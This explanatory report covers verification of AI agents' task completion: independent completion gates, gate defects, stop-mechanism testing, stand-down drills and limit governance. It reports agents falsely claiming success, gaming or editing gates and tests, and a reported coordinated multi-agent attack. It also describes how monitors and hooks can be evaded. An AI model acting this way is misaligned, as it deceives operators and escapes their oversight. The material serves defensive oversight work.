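One run that relied on the agent's own report of completion shows how the losses arose. The agent's first three changes removed unneeded steps and added a clear button, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added social proof (text suggesting that many others had already registered), an email field and a customer's quotation. These are standard recommendations for sign-up pages, but sign-ups fell to 98, 97 and finally 91. Continuing after the useful work is done can therefore make the result worse as well as waste money.

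The stronger model made mistakes in both directions. It accepted a new banner listing benefits as a clean, helpful change, but sign-ups fell by 23. It also rejected rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups, over suspected broken links. Overall, it accepted 5 of the 8 real improvements and 4 of the 10 other changes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Park and Choi argue that the judge lacked information rather than skill. It could work out how large a page was, but it read nothing that showed how much page size affected sign-ups. To test this, they gave the agent a task with visible criteria: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. On this task the same judge accepted every useful change and rejected every useless one. When changes were accepted on the agent's word alone, half of those accepted were still useless,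 because nobody compared them with the criteria.

They also tested whether the third evaluator did better because its feedback told the agent how many sign-ups each change had gained or lost. They repeated those runs without the numbers, so the agent learned only whether the harness had accepted its change. The final average was 110.0, close to the earlier 113.0, so most of the benefit seems to come from undoing bad changes.

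Several of the results follow from the design. An evaluator that accepts only measured gains cannot accept a loss, as Park and Choi point out, so the design guaranteed the zero in the table. The first evaluator is also a weak comparison because it never prompted the agent to look for faults in its own work. The agent's task in each cycle was to raise sign-ups, so its claims may describe what it intended more than what it had checked.

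The size of the effect depends on the simulator, where decorative additions usually reduce sign-ups. With other weights in the simulator, fewer of the agent's changes would have failed. The researchers used a single agent model, which they don't name, and changed their main measure during the study. Their draft plan counted only accepted changes that left sign-ups exactly the same, which would have given all three evaluators an error rate of zero. The published measure also counts accepted changes that reduced sign-ups, which is more sensible. They disclose the change, but a larger study should fix the measure beforehand.

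Even the measured result can mislead. In one cycle, the agent removed the email confirmation step, and sign-ups rose by 7. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. The rejection is listed as a mistake in the table, but many website owners would have made the same decision.

### Why the agent's own check passes bad work

Agents rarely skip checking altogether. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. In each recording, they located the first moment at which the agent had a complete solution. They then rebuilt the machine as it was at that moment, ran the official test, and compared the result with what the agent's own check had found. (Language models located the moments and classified the checks, which adds some error.)

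The agents checked their solutions in 99.5 percent of cases, catching 61 percent of the wrong ones and passing 90 percent of the right ones. When a check found a problem, the solution was wrong 93 percent of the time, but solutions that passed were correct only 52 percent of the time.

The most common cause of false completion reports in DeployBench seems to be that the agent tests something easier than the task requires. One task used a paper on AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the paper's small software library, wrote a toy-model test that passed, recorded the status as success and ended the run. The hidden test ran the paper's training script, which stopped immediately because it needed a missing package that the toy test didn't use.

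Most of these failures came after more than a superficial check, so lack of effort explains them poorly. GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 32 failed runs themselves, and in all 32 they had first run a real script or program from the project. The two weaker models ended 70 failed runs themselves, and in 16 of those they had done only a superficial check, such as confirming that a library would load or displaying a help page.

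The clean-up agent could make the same mistake by checking only that the backup file exists and is about the right size. A damaged backup can pass both checks, but the operator's restore test would catch the damage.

An agent checks its work against its own reading of the task, so if it overlooks a requirement while doing the work, it will probably overlook it again while checking. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, the user wanted a drop-down list for choosing domains. The agent updated one form, saw the project build without errors and reported, "All changes are in place." But separate controls on the same page, for adding and editing entries, still used plain text fields. The build could not reveal this because a program with the wrong kind of field still builds.

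Some agents also apply valid evidence to the wrong copy or version of a project. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy, based on a health check of the previous version. Such reports are hard to doubt because the tests and health checks behind them are real.

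An agent may notice a warning sign and find a harmless explanation for it. In another session, a tool's usual completion message was missing. The agent said the tool didn't print the message in a trial run, which made investigating a possible fault seem unnecessary. The user then produced a trial run that contained the message.

The case that led Park and Choi to their experiment lasted much longer. An agent had been running a consumer website for about six weeks, and it accepted a cycle of its own work if the cycle had produced a new analysis. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, registrations and payments stayed at zero or didn't grow. The agent noticed the stagnation, but describing it also counted as a new analysis. Once the rule changed to require real results, the agent began shipping changes to the site. This is one anonymous case without a comparison, so other causes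 are possible.

All of these failures can happen without any intent to deceive. The same model does both the work and the check, with the same history and understanding of the task, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the other.

### Where self-checks do help

Agents' own checks are still useful during the work. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run, and by at least 14.6 points for every agent. Some of that gain may have come from further work unrelated to the checks. But agents repaired about half of the errors they found, and forbidding self-checks because they are unreliable would probably lose much of this benefit.

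Models can also judge finished work well when they have the evidence, as the visible-criteria task showed. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60 percent. So the agent's history often contains the evidence against a false claim, and a model finds more of it when given detailed instructions on what to look for. These figures are measured against the researchers' own annotations, which they warn may share some of the detector's errors.

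Earlier studies disagree on how well a judge can tell whether an agent completed its task. According to Park and Choi, the benchmark EvilGenie found that a model reading the record was highly effective at catching agents that cheated on coding tests. A 2026 study by Advani tested five judges with five prompts each, and no combination reliably caught agents that falsely claimed success. Cheating may be easier to see in a record than an honest mistake, since it usually requires an odd action, such as editing a test.

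Several of the models in these studies are no longer among the strongest, and newer ones will probably judge their own work better. But better judgement can't make up for missing evidence. If the restore test has never run, nothing in the clean-up agent's history shows that the backup can be restored.

### How accurate a self-report would have to be

Whether a self-report is good enough depends on the price of a mistake. Let r be the probability that a claim of success is true, H the harm from relying on a false one, and V the cost of an independent check. If that check is itself reliable, it is worth its cost when (1 − r) × H is greater than V. The operator can therefore rely on the agent's word only if

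r ≥ 1 − V / H.

With invented costs, the required accuracy looks like this:

| Task | Harm from a false report | Cost of a check | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a folder of old log files | $2 | $1 | 50% |
| Prepare figures for a weekly meeting | $100 | $2 | 98% |
| Make a backup and delete the old records | $20,000 | $5 | 99.975% |

In the study by Luo and colleagues, solutions that passed the agent's own check were correct about 52 percent of the time. At that rate, the operator could trust the agent with the log files but not with the other two tasks.

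The 52 percent is not a fixed property of the check, however, because it also depends on how often the work was right to begin with. A correct solution passed the agents' checks about 90 percent of the time and a wrong one about 39 percent. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by 0.90 / 0.39, or about 2.3. If the check stays equally good on other work, the results are:

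| Solutions correct before the check | Correct among those that pass it |
|---|---|
| 31% | 51% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 95.5% |
| 99% | 99.6% |

So for a good agent, work that passes a self-check is a little less than half as likely to be wrong as unchecked work. To reach 99.975 percent on the clean-up, the agent would have to do the work wrong on no more than about one night in 1,700, even before the self-check. The operator would need about 5,100 nights, or 14 years, without a failure to show this with 95 percent confidence, so a nightly restore test is much more practical.

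A report that the work is *not* finished deserves more trust. Agents in DeployBench ended 33 runs with the status "partial", and 32 of those installations failed the hidden test. In one of these runs, GPT-5.4-Mini tried to get a 2011 storage system to work on a modern machine, fixed the easier incompatibilities and reported that it couldn't solve the rest. A harness can usually act on such a report at once, by alerting the operator or starting another attempt, and save the independent check for claims of success. If the report is wrong, the usual result is some unnecessary work, provided that another attempt can't damage what is already finished.

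## Building an independent completion check

A completion gate is a separate check that alone decides whether a task counts as done. The agent can still report that it has finished, but the report does not affect the decision. For the database clean-up, the gate would run the restore test and the record count itself and ignore any message saying that both had passed.

### Worker, gate and budget

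Bhardwaj and colleagues build their loop from a worker that attempts the task, a gate that judges the result and a budget that limits the attempts. The worker is usually an agent. Before the run, the operator lists the files it may not write, which include the gate's code, its reference data and the settings that determine which tests run. Each attempt then goes like this:

1. The worker changes files in its own area.
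2. The harness scans the protected files. If any of them have changed, it ends the run before the gate judges anything.
3. The gate reads the result, but none of the worker's messages, and returns a verdict.
4. The harness adds the verdict to a log.
5. If the gate passed the work, the run ends as done. If the gate rejected it, the worker tries again until the budget runs out.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this loop with workers that cheated. One only claimed to have finished, another edited the gate, and a third added a settings file to change which tests would run. None of their runs was marked as done.

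A misconfigured coding agent provided an unplanned test. When asked to create a file, it put the file in its own folder, outside the workspace, and reported "Created and verified". During the experiment, the gate had rejected all four of the agent's attempts on every task because the workspace was unchanged.

### Pass, reject or unable to judge

The gate may be unable to read a garbled file. If the worker wrote the file, the work is bad and the worker should try again. If the file is the gate's own reference data, trying again can't help, because the worker isn't allowed to change it. The error looks the same in both cases, so Bhardwaj and colleagues decide whether to retry based on who owns the file, which the operator settled before the run.

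| Verdict | When the gate returns it | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The result meets the condition | Ends the run as done |
| Reject | The result is missing, empty, unreadable or wrong | Gives the worker the reason and another attempt |
| Unable to judge | Someone called the gate incorrectly, or its own files are missing or unreadable | Stops and reports an error |

A gate that relies on another machine, such as a test server, would also need to return "unable to judge" when that machine fails.

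A completion check has to reject an empty result, because the worker's job was to produce something and it needs to know that nothing is there. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that 24 of their own checks returned "unable to judge" instead, so a worker that wrote a garbled file ended the run when it could have fixed the file on the next attempt. The mistake also distorted their measurements. In one test of 233 altered results, the gates gave no judgement on 84, and the error rate looked perfect because those cases were left out of the calculation.

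### What "done" proves

The loop can report "done" at only one point, immediately after the harness logs a pass from the gate. No condition for reaching that point depends on the worker's messages, so every run that ends as done has a logged pass, whatever the worker claimed. A job with several tasks is done only when every task is, so its log contains a pass for each one. This remains true if a later failure makes the harness repeat a finished task, because the argument doesn't depend on task order.

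An outsider can check the log without repeating the work. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so if someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. The last entry, which contains the final verdict, lacks this protection because no entry follows it. Anyone able to rewrite the whole file could also recalculate every hash. The operator should therefore copy the hash of the last entry to a place the agent can't reach.

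The proof doesn't show that the work deserved to pass, since it would also hold for a gate that accepted everything. A separate gate can still share the worker's mistakes. If the same model wrote the gate and did the work, it may have misread the requirement both times. The proof covers the written procedure, but the software that carries it out has only been tested.

### Two ways to pass bad work

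One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' gates checked a ledger by requiring that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so a worker could pass by deleting every transaction. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this defect vacuity, because the gate can pass when the thing it is supposed to check is absent. A reviewer could easily miss it, since each condition is correct on its own.

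The repaired gate keeps a list of the original transactions and rejects the work if any are missing. Requiring at least one transaction would catch an empty ledger but not one that had lost only some of its transactions.

A gate can also fail to find bad citations because of how it searches, and then treat their absence as a pass. One gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, searched the document for citations that fitted the pattern, and compared each one with the list. The invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100" passed because the list didn't include that series of reports. The search never found the citation, so the gate treated the document as having no bad citations.

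Such existence checks don't catch self-attestation, the defect in the "backup_verified" file, because nothing is missing. For example, if the clean-up agent supplied the expected number of remaining records, the count would match no matter how many customers it had deleted.

*Nidus* (2026), a preprint on AI-assisted engineering, describes a real case in which an agent submitted the status "passed" for features it had never tested. A subtler case comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness, which required every pass to include a written reason. To check for a blank reason, the code called a function that belonged to the reason itself. The harness therefore accepted a blank reason specially made so that this function returned "looks-fine".

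Ng and colleagues make a similar distinction between hard and soft evidence. Hard evidence, such as a repeated test or a comparison of two database snapshots, can be checked against something outside the agent. A model's written reasoning is soft because accepting it means trusting the model.

### How often gates are wrong

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their gates by taking finished work that a gate had accepted, damaging it in a known way and running the gate again. If the gate still passed the work, they counted it as a false accept.

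Simple programs did some of the damage by emptying a file or replacing its contents with blank space or filler text. Five coding agents did the rest. Each agent saw a task's purpose and the finished work, but not the gate, and had to make an edit that met the wording of the requirement while defeating its purpose.

These tests exposed 47 defects in gates that had passed review and been released. In 34 of them, a gate accepted bad work. Fourteen of those 34 remained after a partial repair, so the total may count some gates more than once. In another 11, a gate returned "unable to judge" when it should have rejected the work, and in 2 it rejected good work. The paper attributes all 47 to vacuity, which doesn't fit this breakdown.

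After the repairs, they tested the same kinds of damage again. Then, without changing the gates, they tried a new kind of damage that kept the structure of the work but removed its content. For example, a contract kept its headings but lost the text beneath them.

| Damage | Bad work accepted | 95% interval for the rate | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kinds used to find and repair the defects | 0 of 209 | 0–1.8% | 0 of 62 |
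| A new kind, with the gates unchanged | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 14.4–35.4% | 0 of 35 |

The zero in the first row mainly shows that the team had already fixed every fault those kinds of damage could reveal. Three of the 14 new failures involved contracts or policies with nothing under their headings. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already found and fixed that fault in a fourth gate, for operating manuals, but hadn't checked the other gates for it.

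The new test first seemed to find 21 false accepts in 67 cases. The researchers excluded seven of the 21 because the damage had not broken the requirement. For example, one gate checked that tests contained no fixed waiting times, and emptying the tests had also removed the waiting times.

Neither rate predicts how another operator's gates will perform, because the tested gates all came from one team and an honest agent may rarely submit a contract without any text. But the difference between 0 and 23.3 percent is a good reason not to trust a gate that has passed only the tests used to repair it.

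### Retries give bad work more chances

A gate that sometimes accepts bad work gets another opportunity to do so at every attempt. If the probability of a false accept is α each time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* bad attempts passes is

1 − (1 − α)^n.

At α = 23.3 percent, the chance that the check accepts at least one of three bad attempts is 1 − 0.767³, or about 55 percent. With ten bad attempts, the chance would be 93 percent. Even at α = 1.8 percent, it would be about 17 percent over ten bad attempts.

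The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is only roughly true. A deterministic check gives the same result each time it runs on the same work, so a worker can't get a bad result accepted by resubmitting it. A worker that uses each rejection to try something different could get bad work accepted more often than the formula predicts. The cap on attempts also limits how many chances bad work has to pass, so an operator who raises it to help the worker finish should retest the check.

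### Adding a model as a judge

A model can judge requirements that are hard to reduce to an exact check, such as whether a summary is fair. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept the work only if it passes both the exact check and the model's review, so that the model's approval can't override a failed exact check.

Requiring work to pass both the exact check and the judge can't increase false accepts compared with using the exact check alone, because any bad work that passes both would also have passed the exact check. This is true however unreliable the judge is. Suppose the exact check alone would accept 20 of 100 bad results. If the judge catches 12 of those, eight get through. If the worker persuades the judge to approve everything, all 20 get through, the same number as with no judge.

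When both checks must pass, the judge may block good work. If the exact check accepts all of 100 good results and the judge rejects 15, the harness sends those 15 back. Accepting work when *either* check passes would let those 15 through, but it would also let through anything the judge was persuaded to approve. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software accepts only "both" as the rule for combining the checks.

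The guarantee applies to a single result, not to a whole run. If the judge wrongly rejects a good result, the worker tries again and may introduce a fault that neither check detects. The run could then end with a faulty result, even though the exact check alone would have accepted the good first attempt.

### Evidence at each step

A gate at the end gives the operator little information about how the agent got there, and a pass can go out of date if the work changes afterwards. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) addresses outdated passes with a method that lets software work move to a new stage, such as "tested" or "ready to merge", only with fresh evidence about the current version of the code.

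 Their experiment covered 1,800 cases with planted problems and counted how often the work passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones:

- 31 cases with a simple loop;
- 14 cases with a reviewer whose verdict did not control the next stage;
- 2 cases when the work could not continue without passing review.

The last two versions used nearly the same amount of computing, so most of the difference between them probably comes from enforcing the review. Wang found the same pattern when a safety flag ended the run instead of only appearing in a log. The improvement over the simple loop is 1.6 percentage points, and the 1,800 cases come from only 24 tasks and one family of models. The software also rejected all 18 kinds of evidence tampering that Huang and colleagues tried.

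*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ECLoop, a layer between a coding agent and the code it works on. ECLoop checks whether the agent has investigated enough before acting. A language model writes a list of conditions for each task. One might require the agent to look at every part of the program that uses a function before editing it. Ordinary code then checks the record of the agent's commands and holds back an edit or a final submission until the agent has met the relevant conditions.

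On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ECLoop raised the share of tasks solved by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points across two models and two harnesses, and cut token use by 1.4 to 12.1 percent. Asking the agent to review and revise its own finished work slightly lowered the share solved. In a smaller test of 100 tasks, the agent solved 68 with the full system and 58 when it saw the missing evidence but ECLoop didn't hold back its actions.

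ECLoop confirms that the agent opened the right files, but it is not a completion gate. The agent may still misunderstand the files, and ECLoop lets an action through after holding it three times, as RefineAct and JevAct do. Xu and colleagues trace the few tasks that ECLoop made worse to actions it let through this way.

Stricter evidence rules can stop good work from finishing. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) required every report, review and approval to match the exact version of the work and the exact assignment. None of the 19 scored runs completed the required steps within the 30-minute task limit, although 7 had produced correct code. An ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20 tasks, and an agent with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19. The study is small, and the researchers cut it short after seeing interim results, so the differences in correct code are uncertain,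 but the failure of all 19 runs to finish is much clearer.

*Loop Engineering* (2026) reports one case in which a version check worked as intended. The code had changed since it was approved and tested, so the workflow stopped instead of reusing the earlier approval and test results.

### Completion features in coding tools

Current coding tools offer several ways to decide when a task is finished. They differ in who judges the work and what evidence the judge gets.

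| Feature | Who judges | From what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's harness | The agent | Its own view of the work |
| Claude Code without a goal | The agent | Its own view of the work |
| Claude Code's `/goal` command | A smaller model | The conversation |
| Claude Code's stop hook, with a script | The operator's script | Whatever the script reads or runs |
| Microsoft's Agent Framework | Evaluators or fixed conditions chosen by the developer | Whatever the developer gives them |

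With `/goal`, the user types a condition such as "all tests pass". Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small model checks the condition after each turn and answers "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". This model can't run commands or open files, so it depends on what the working agent has put in the conversation. That can include real test output as well as the agent's claims, but the agent chooses which tests to run and may have edited them. A user can add "or stop after 20 turns", but the same model also judges that clause from the conversation, so it isn't a hard limit.

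cusy's *Verify* (2026), a guide for developers, claims that `/goal` ensures an unattended run is completed correctly. That is too strong for a judge that can't inspect the work.

A stop hook is a script or prompt that runs when the agent tries to finish. A script can run the tests itself and send the agent back to work if they fail, which makes it the closest of these features to an independent gate. But it is independent only if the agent can't change it. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* shows how to block the agent's editing tools from changing protected files, then warns that the agent can still change them with shell commands. The operator therefore has to use a sandbox that prevents the agent from writing to the hook, its settings and the tests.

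A hook that always sends the agent back could keep it running forever, so Anthropic provides a value the script can check to avoid this. If the script then lets the agent stop, the run has ended without passing, and the operator's scheduler needs to record it as a failure.

Microsoft's evaluators run in the same software as the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues say this may be good engineering, but it doesn't give the separation their proof requires.

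### A gate for the database clean-up

The operator's original two tests miss several kinds of failure. A better gate needs reference data collected before the run. The harness uses its own credentials to list every customer record with a hash of its contents. It then applies the company's retention rule to divide the list into records to keep and records to delete. The agent can't write to either list.

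When the agent reports that it has finished, or a limit ends the run, the harness removes the agent's write access so that the data can't change during the check. The gate then goes through these steps:

1. Check that both lists are readable and not empty. If they aren't, return "unable to judge".
2. Load the backup into an empty database on a test server. If the backup is missing or won't load, reject.
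3. Compare the restored records with the hashes from before the run. If any are missing or different, reject.
4. Check that every record on the keep list is still in the live database with the same contents. If not, reject.
5. Check that no record on the delete list remains. If any do, reject.

Steps 3 and 4 have to allow for changes recorded in the database's log as made by customers or staff. Otherwise, the gate would reject good work whenever someone placed an order overnight.

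| What happened | Original two tests | New gate |
|---|---|---|
| The backup loads without an error but contains no records | May pass | Reject |
| The agent deleted 50 current customers before the backup and left 50 old records | Pass | Reject |
| The agent kept the right number of records but blanked their contents after the backup | Pass | Reject |
| The agent wrote "restore test passed" in a file but made no backup | Reject | Reject |
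| A faulty retention rule produced an empty delete list | May pass | Unable to judge |
| The test server is down | Not specified | Unable to judge |

The empty delete list poses the same problem as the missing law reports, because "no record on the list remains" is always true of an empty list. On a night with nothing to delete, this causes a false alarm, which the operator can avoid by not starting the run.

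A rejection shouldn't always lead to another attempt. If a few old records remain, the agent can continue. If current customers' records are missing, the harness should leave the agent's access off and call a person, since the agent that deleted them may do more damage trying to restore them.

### When the work narrows to the test

A common objection is that an agent will do whatever passes the gate and neglect the rest of the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues' planted edits show how this could happen. One kept a required heading in a contract but reversed the obligation beneath it. Another split a password in two so that a password scan missed it. Several deleted the item that broke a rule instead of correcting it. The agents that made these edits had instructions to defeat the task's purpose, so the examples don't show how often an ordinary agent would do the same.

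The danger is greater when the check measures the requirement poorly. One gate passes prose as readable if its sentences average no more than 25 words, and a worker can meet that limit by cutting good sentences in half. In Park and Choi's website experiment, removing email confirmation increased sign-ups, which counted as an improvement in the measured result.

Systems that enforced evidence requirements had mixed results on tests hidden from the agents. ECLoop's agents solved more tasks, and the enforced reviews in *Proof-or-Stop* left fewer hidden failures. But in the small study by Zhao and colleagues, agents under the strict evidence rules produced correct code less often than an ordinary agent, although the extra steps also took some of their 30 minutes. The gains with ECLoop and *Proof-or-Stop* suggest that requiring an agent to pass a check before it can finish doesn't necessarily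 make it neglect qualities the check doesn't measure. The effect probably depends on whether passing requires useful work, such as reading the relevant code, or only output that looks a certain way.

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that people should use their judgement when they write the check, because others can then review it. The team also found that more requirements were checkable than they had expected. They had set aside four of the planted faults as impossible for a program to detect, but when they tried, they could detect all four.

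That approach suits a nightly clean-up, because its requirements stay the same and its failures are easy to describe. It is less suited to a letter apologising to the affected customers, where a gate could check the names and dates but a person should decide whether the letter is ready to send.

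## Testing the stop and measuring its cost

If the clean-up agent breaks, the operator finds out the next morning because the old records are still there, but a broken stop can go unnoticed for years. Suppose an update renames the agent's deletion tool from `delete_rows` to `remove_rows`, and the monitor still counts only rows deleted through `delete_rows`. The count stays at zero, every run looks normal, and the limit of 1,000 rows has no effect.

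Failing closed doesn't solve this problem, because it protects against a check that returns no answer. This monitor returns an answer every time, and the answer is wrong. The operator can find the fault only by trying to break the rule, for example by having a test agent request 1,001 deletions on a copy of the database.

### How often to test

Engineers face the same problem with relief valves and other safety devices that may sit idle for years. Let λ be the rate at which the device silently fails and T the time between tests. If each test finds and repairs any failure, the probability of a failure between two tests is about λT. The failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for half the interval before the next test reveals it. The share of time without protection is therefore

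average unavailability ≈ λT / 2.

If the stop fails silently once per 1,000 days on average and is tested every 90 days, it is out of order 4.5 percent of the time (0.001 × 90 / 2). Weekly tests reduce this to 0.35 percent. If the agent does something that calls for the stop once a year, the stop will fail to work about once in 22 years with 90-day tests and once in 286 years with weekly tests. Without any tests, there is a 63 percent chance that the stop has failed by day 1,000.

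More frequent tests cost more. Let C be the cost of a test, d the number of times per day that the stop is needed, and H the harm each time it doesn't work. The expected daily cost is C/T + dHλT/2, which is lowest at

T = √(2C / (dHλ)).

For an invented harm of 20,000 dollars and one stop needed per year, a test that takes 50 dollars of staff time is worth running about every 43 days, and an automated test that costs 1 dollar about every 6 days.

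These formulas assume that a test detects every kind of failure. Suppose a weekly test detects 90 percent of them, and only a full yearly drill detects the rest. The average unavailability is then 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 18.25, or about 2.1 percent, which is six times the figure for a perfect weekly test. Most of this unavailability comes from the 10 percent of failures that the weekly test misses, so making the test more thorough would help more than running it every day.

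A valve wears out, but software usually breaks when someone changes it or when something it depends on changes, such as a tool's name, a price list or a password. The operator should therefore test the stop after every such change as well as on a schedule. Knight Capital moved its counting function in 2005 without checking that the old code still stopped, and the fault stayed hidden for seven years.

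A useful test for the clean-up agent would try to break each rule in turn. It would also include a harmless run that should finish, because otherwise a monitor that blocked everything would pass. The test should also switch off the service that verifies backups, to confirm that the harness then blocks deletions.

### What 120 successes show

In Munirathinam's last experiment, code in the harness stopped 120 of 120 runs. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^120. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 2.5 percent, so the failure rate is below about 2.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. A common shortcut for estimating this bound is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

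| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 120 trials would have raised the upper limit to about 3.9 percent.

The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Munirathinam's simulated runs provide no evidence about an overloaded harness or a script that is already running.

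It is also doubtful that trials are independent when ordinary code does the stopping. The same code given the same input will usually do the same thing, so 120 identical trials may provide little more evidence than one. An operator learns more from varied trials, such as stopping the system during a long deletion, during a model query, while the network is slow, and just after a restart.

### A stand-down drill for a group of agents

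Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends giving agents no access to systems until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop. The test is a "stand-down drill", in which staff check that, after the order, the agent can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. Staff should run the drill while agents are working as a team.

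The article gives the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as its reason. METR's investigation found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this coordination.

The more agents a group has, the harder it is to stop them all. Suppose each agent fails to stop 2.5 percent of the time, the highest rate consistent with 120 successes. If the failures are independent, at least one agent in a group of ten will keep running in about 22 percent of drills. Dependencies between agents may also interfere with a stop. For example, a coordinating agent might treat a stopped agent as a crashed one and start a replacement.

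Suppose the company now has ten agents cleaning up ten regional databases. A drill could go like this:

1. **List the agents.** Staff write down every agent, sub-agent, credential and scheduled job. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, quoted by IT Brew, recommends such an inventory, and dividing agents into small groups that existing cloud controls can manage.
2. **Set the pass mark.** They decide beforehand how long the stop may take, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result.
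3. **Create a realistic load.** All ten agents work at full speed on copies of the databases. At least one has a long deletion in progress, one has a sub-agent on another server, and one has scheduled a job for later.
4. **Give the order.** The person who would be on duty at night uses the real procedure, at a time the other staff don't know in advance.
5. **Check independent records.** Staff look for activity in the logs of the database, the network, the cloud provider and the model provider. They don't rely on the agents' messages or on the harness's report that it has stopped everything.
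6. **Try to get back in.** They attempt a login with every credential on the list, and look in the logs for any identity that isn't on it.
7. **Keep watching.** The drill continues until after the last scheduled job was due and the last credential should have expired.

The result might look like this invented timeline:

| Time after the order | Entry in the independent records |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | The tool gateway refuses a request for the first time |
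| 35 seconds | The model provider sends its last output |
| 1 minute 50 seconds | The database finishes a deletion that was already running |
| 9 minutes 40 seconds | A sub-agent on another server makes its last query |
| 15 minutes | A scheduled deletion tries to log in, and the database refuses |

The harness might record a stopping time of 4 seconds, and the model provider 35 seconds. The company should use 9 minutes and 40 seconds, because an agent could still reach customer data until then, and should use the same delay to calculate the margin below a limit. The systems' clocks have to agree, or the recorded order of events will be unreliable.

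A drill should end with a restart. Staff need to know whether the stop left any table locked or half changed, and how long it takes to get the agents working again. If recovery takes two days, the person on duty may hesitate to order a stop in a real emergency.

### Who may change a limit

A limit that passes every test gives no protection if someone raises it the next day. The agent must not be able to change it, and the person with the most to gain from a higher limit shouldn't be able to change it alone. Lowering a limit is less dangerous for a task like the clean-up, where stopping early does little harm.

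| Change | Who decides | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a limit | Anyone on duty | Nothing |
| Raise a limit for one night | The operator and a second person | They record a reason and an expiry time |
| Raise a limit permanently | Someone who isn't responsible for finishing the task | Staff recalculate the worst case and test just below and just above the new limit |
| Edit a rule's code or a tool it monitors | The maintainer and a reviewer | The new version stops a planted violation and lets a harmless run finish |
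| Switch a rule off | The same people as for a permanent increase | The harness withdraws the access that the rule protects |

Temporary increases should expire automatically, because people forget to reverse them. Each entry in the change log should give the old and new values, the reason for the change, who requested and approved it, when it took effect and the test result. The log belongs on a system that neither the agent nor the person requesting the change can edit. Every night, the harness can compare the values in use with the last approved ones and refuse to start if they differ.

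Some settings control a stop even though they aren't usually described as limits. One example is the number of characters from each message that the harness passes to a model that checks the agent's actions. If the number is too low, the text may omit the fact that justifies an action, so changing this setting needs the same review as changing a spending limit.

### When exact checks helped agents finish

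Enforcement could make agents less useful by blocking some of their actions. The best evidence on whether it does comes from tau-bench and its successor, tau2-bench. In both, an agent deals with a simulated airline or shop customer, follows a written policy and makes changes in a database. The score depends on whether the database ends in the right state.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that exact checks raised the success rate. In the airline tasks, the cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, even if the policy forbids it. The agent receives no error and may report success. They observed that 78 percent of failures with the small model GPT-4o-mini were silent in this way.

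Four checks, written in ordinary code, compared each change the agent requested with the current database before the change could be made. One check blocked cancellations that the policy didn't allow, one checked baggage charges, one kept the number of passengers fixed, and one required the agent to read a record before changing it. When a check rejected a request, the agent received the reason and could try something else.

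Over 250 runs, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 21 points for the gain. Repeating the test with 750 new runs per version gave almost the same gain. Agents also became more consistent, as the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8 to 26 percent. On one task, in which the customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation, agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 attempts, while those without succeeded at most once in 16.

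Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that the blocking caused the improvement, rather than some other difference between the two versions.

The checks varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked request with the correct solution to the task:

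| Check | Requests blocked | Rightly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation allowed | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Record read before a change | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Deterministic code can therefore still be wrong. The baggage check gave the same answer every time, but 40 of its 42 blocks stopped actions the agent should have taken.

The paper attributes almost the whole gain to the cancellation check, but its removal test supports this only weakly. Removing that check from a set of five apparently lowered success by only 2 points, though it supposedly accounts for a gain of 12. It was the only check whose removal lowered success.

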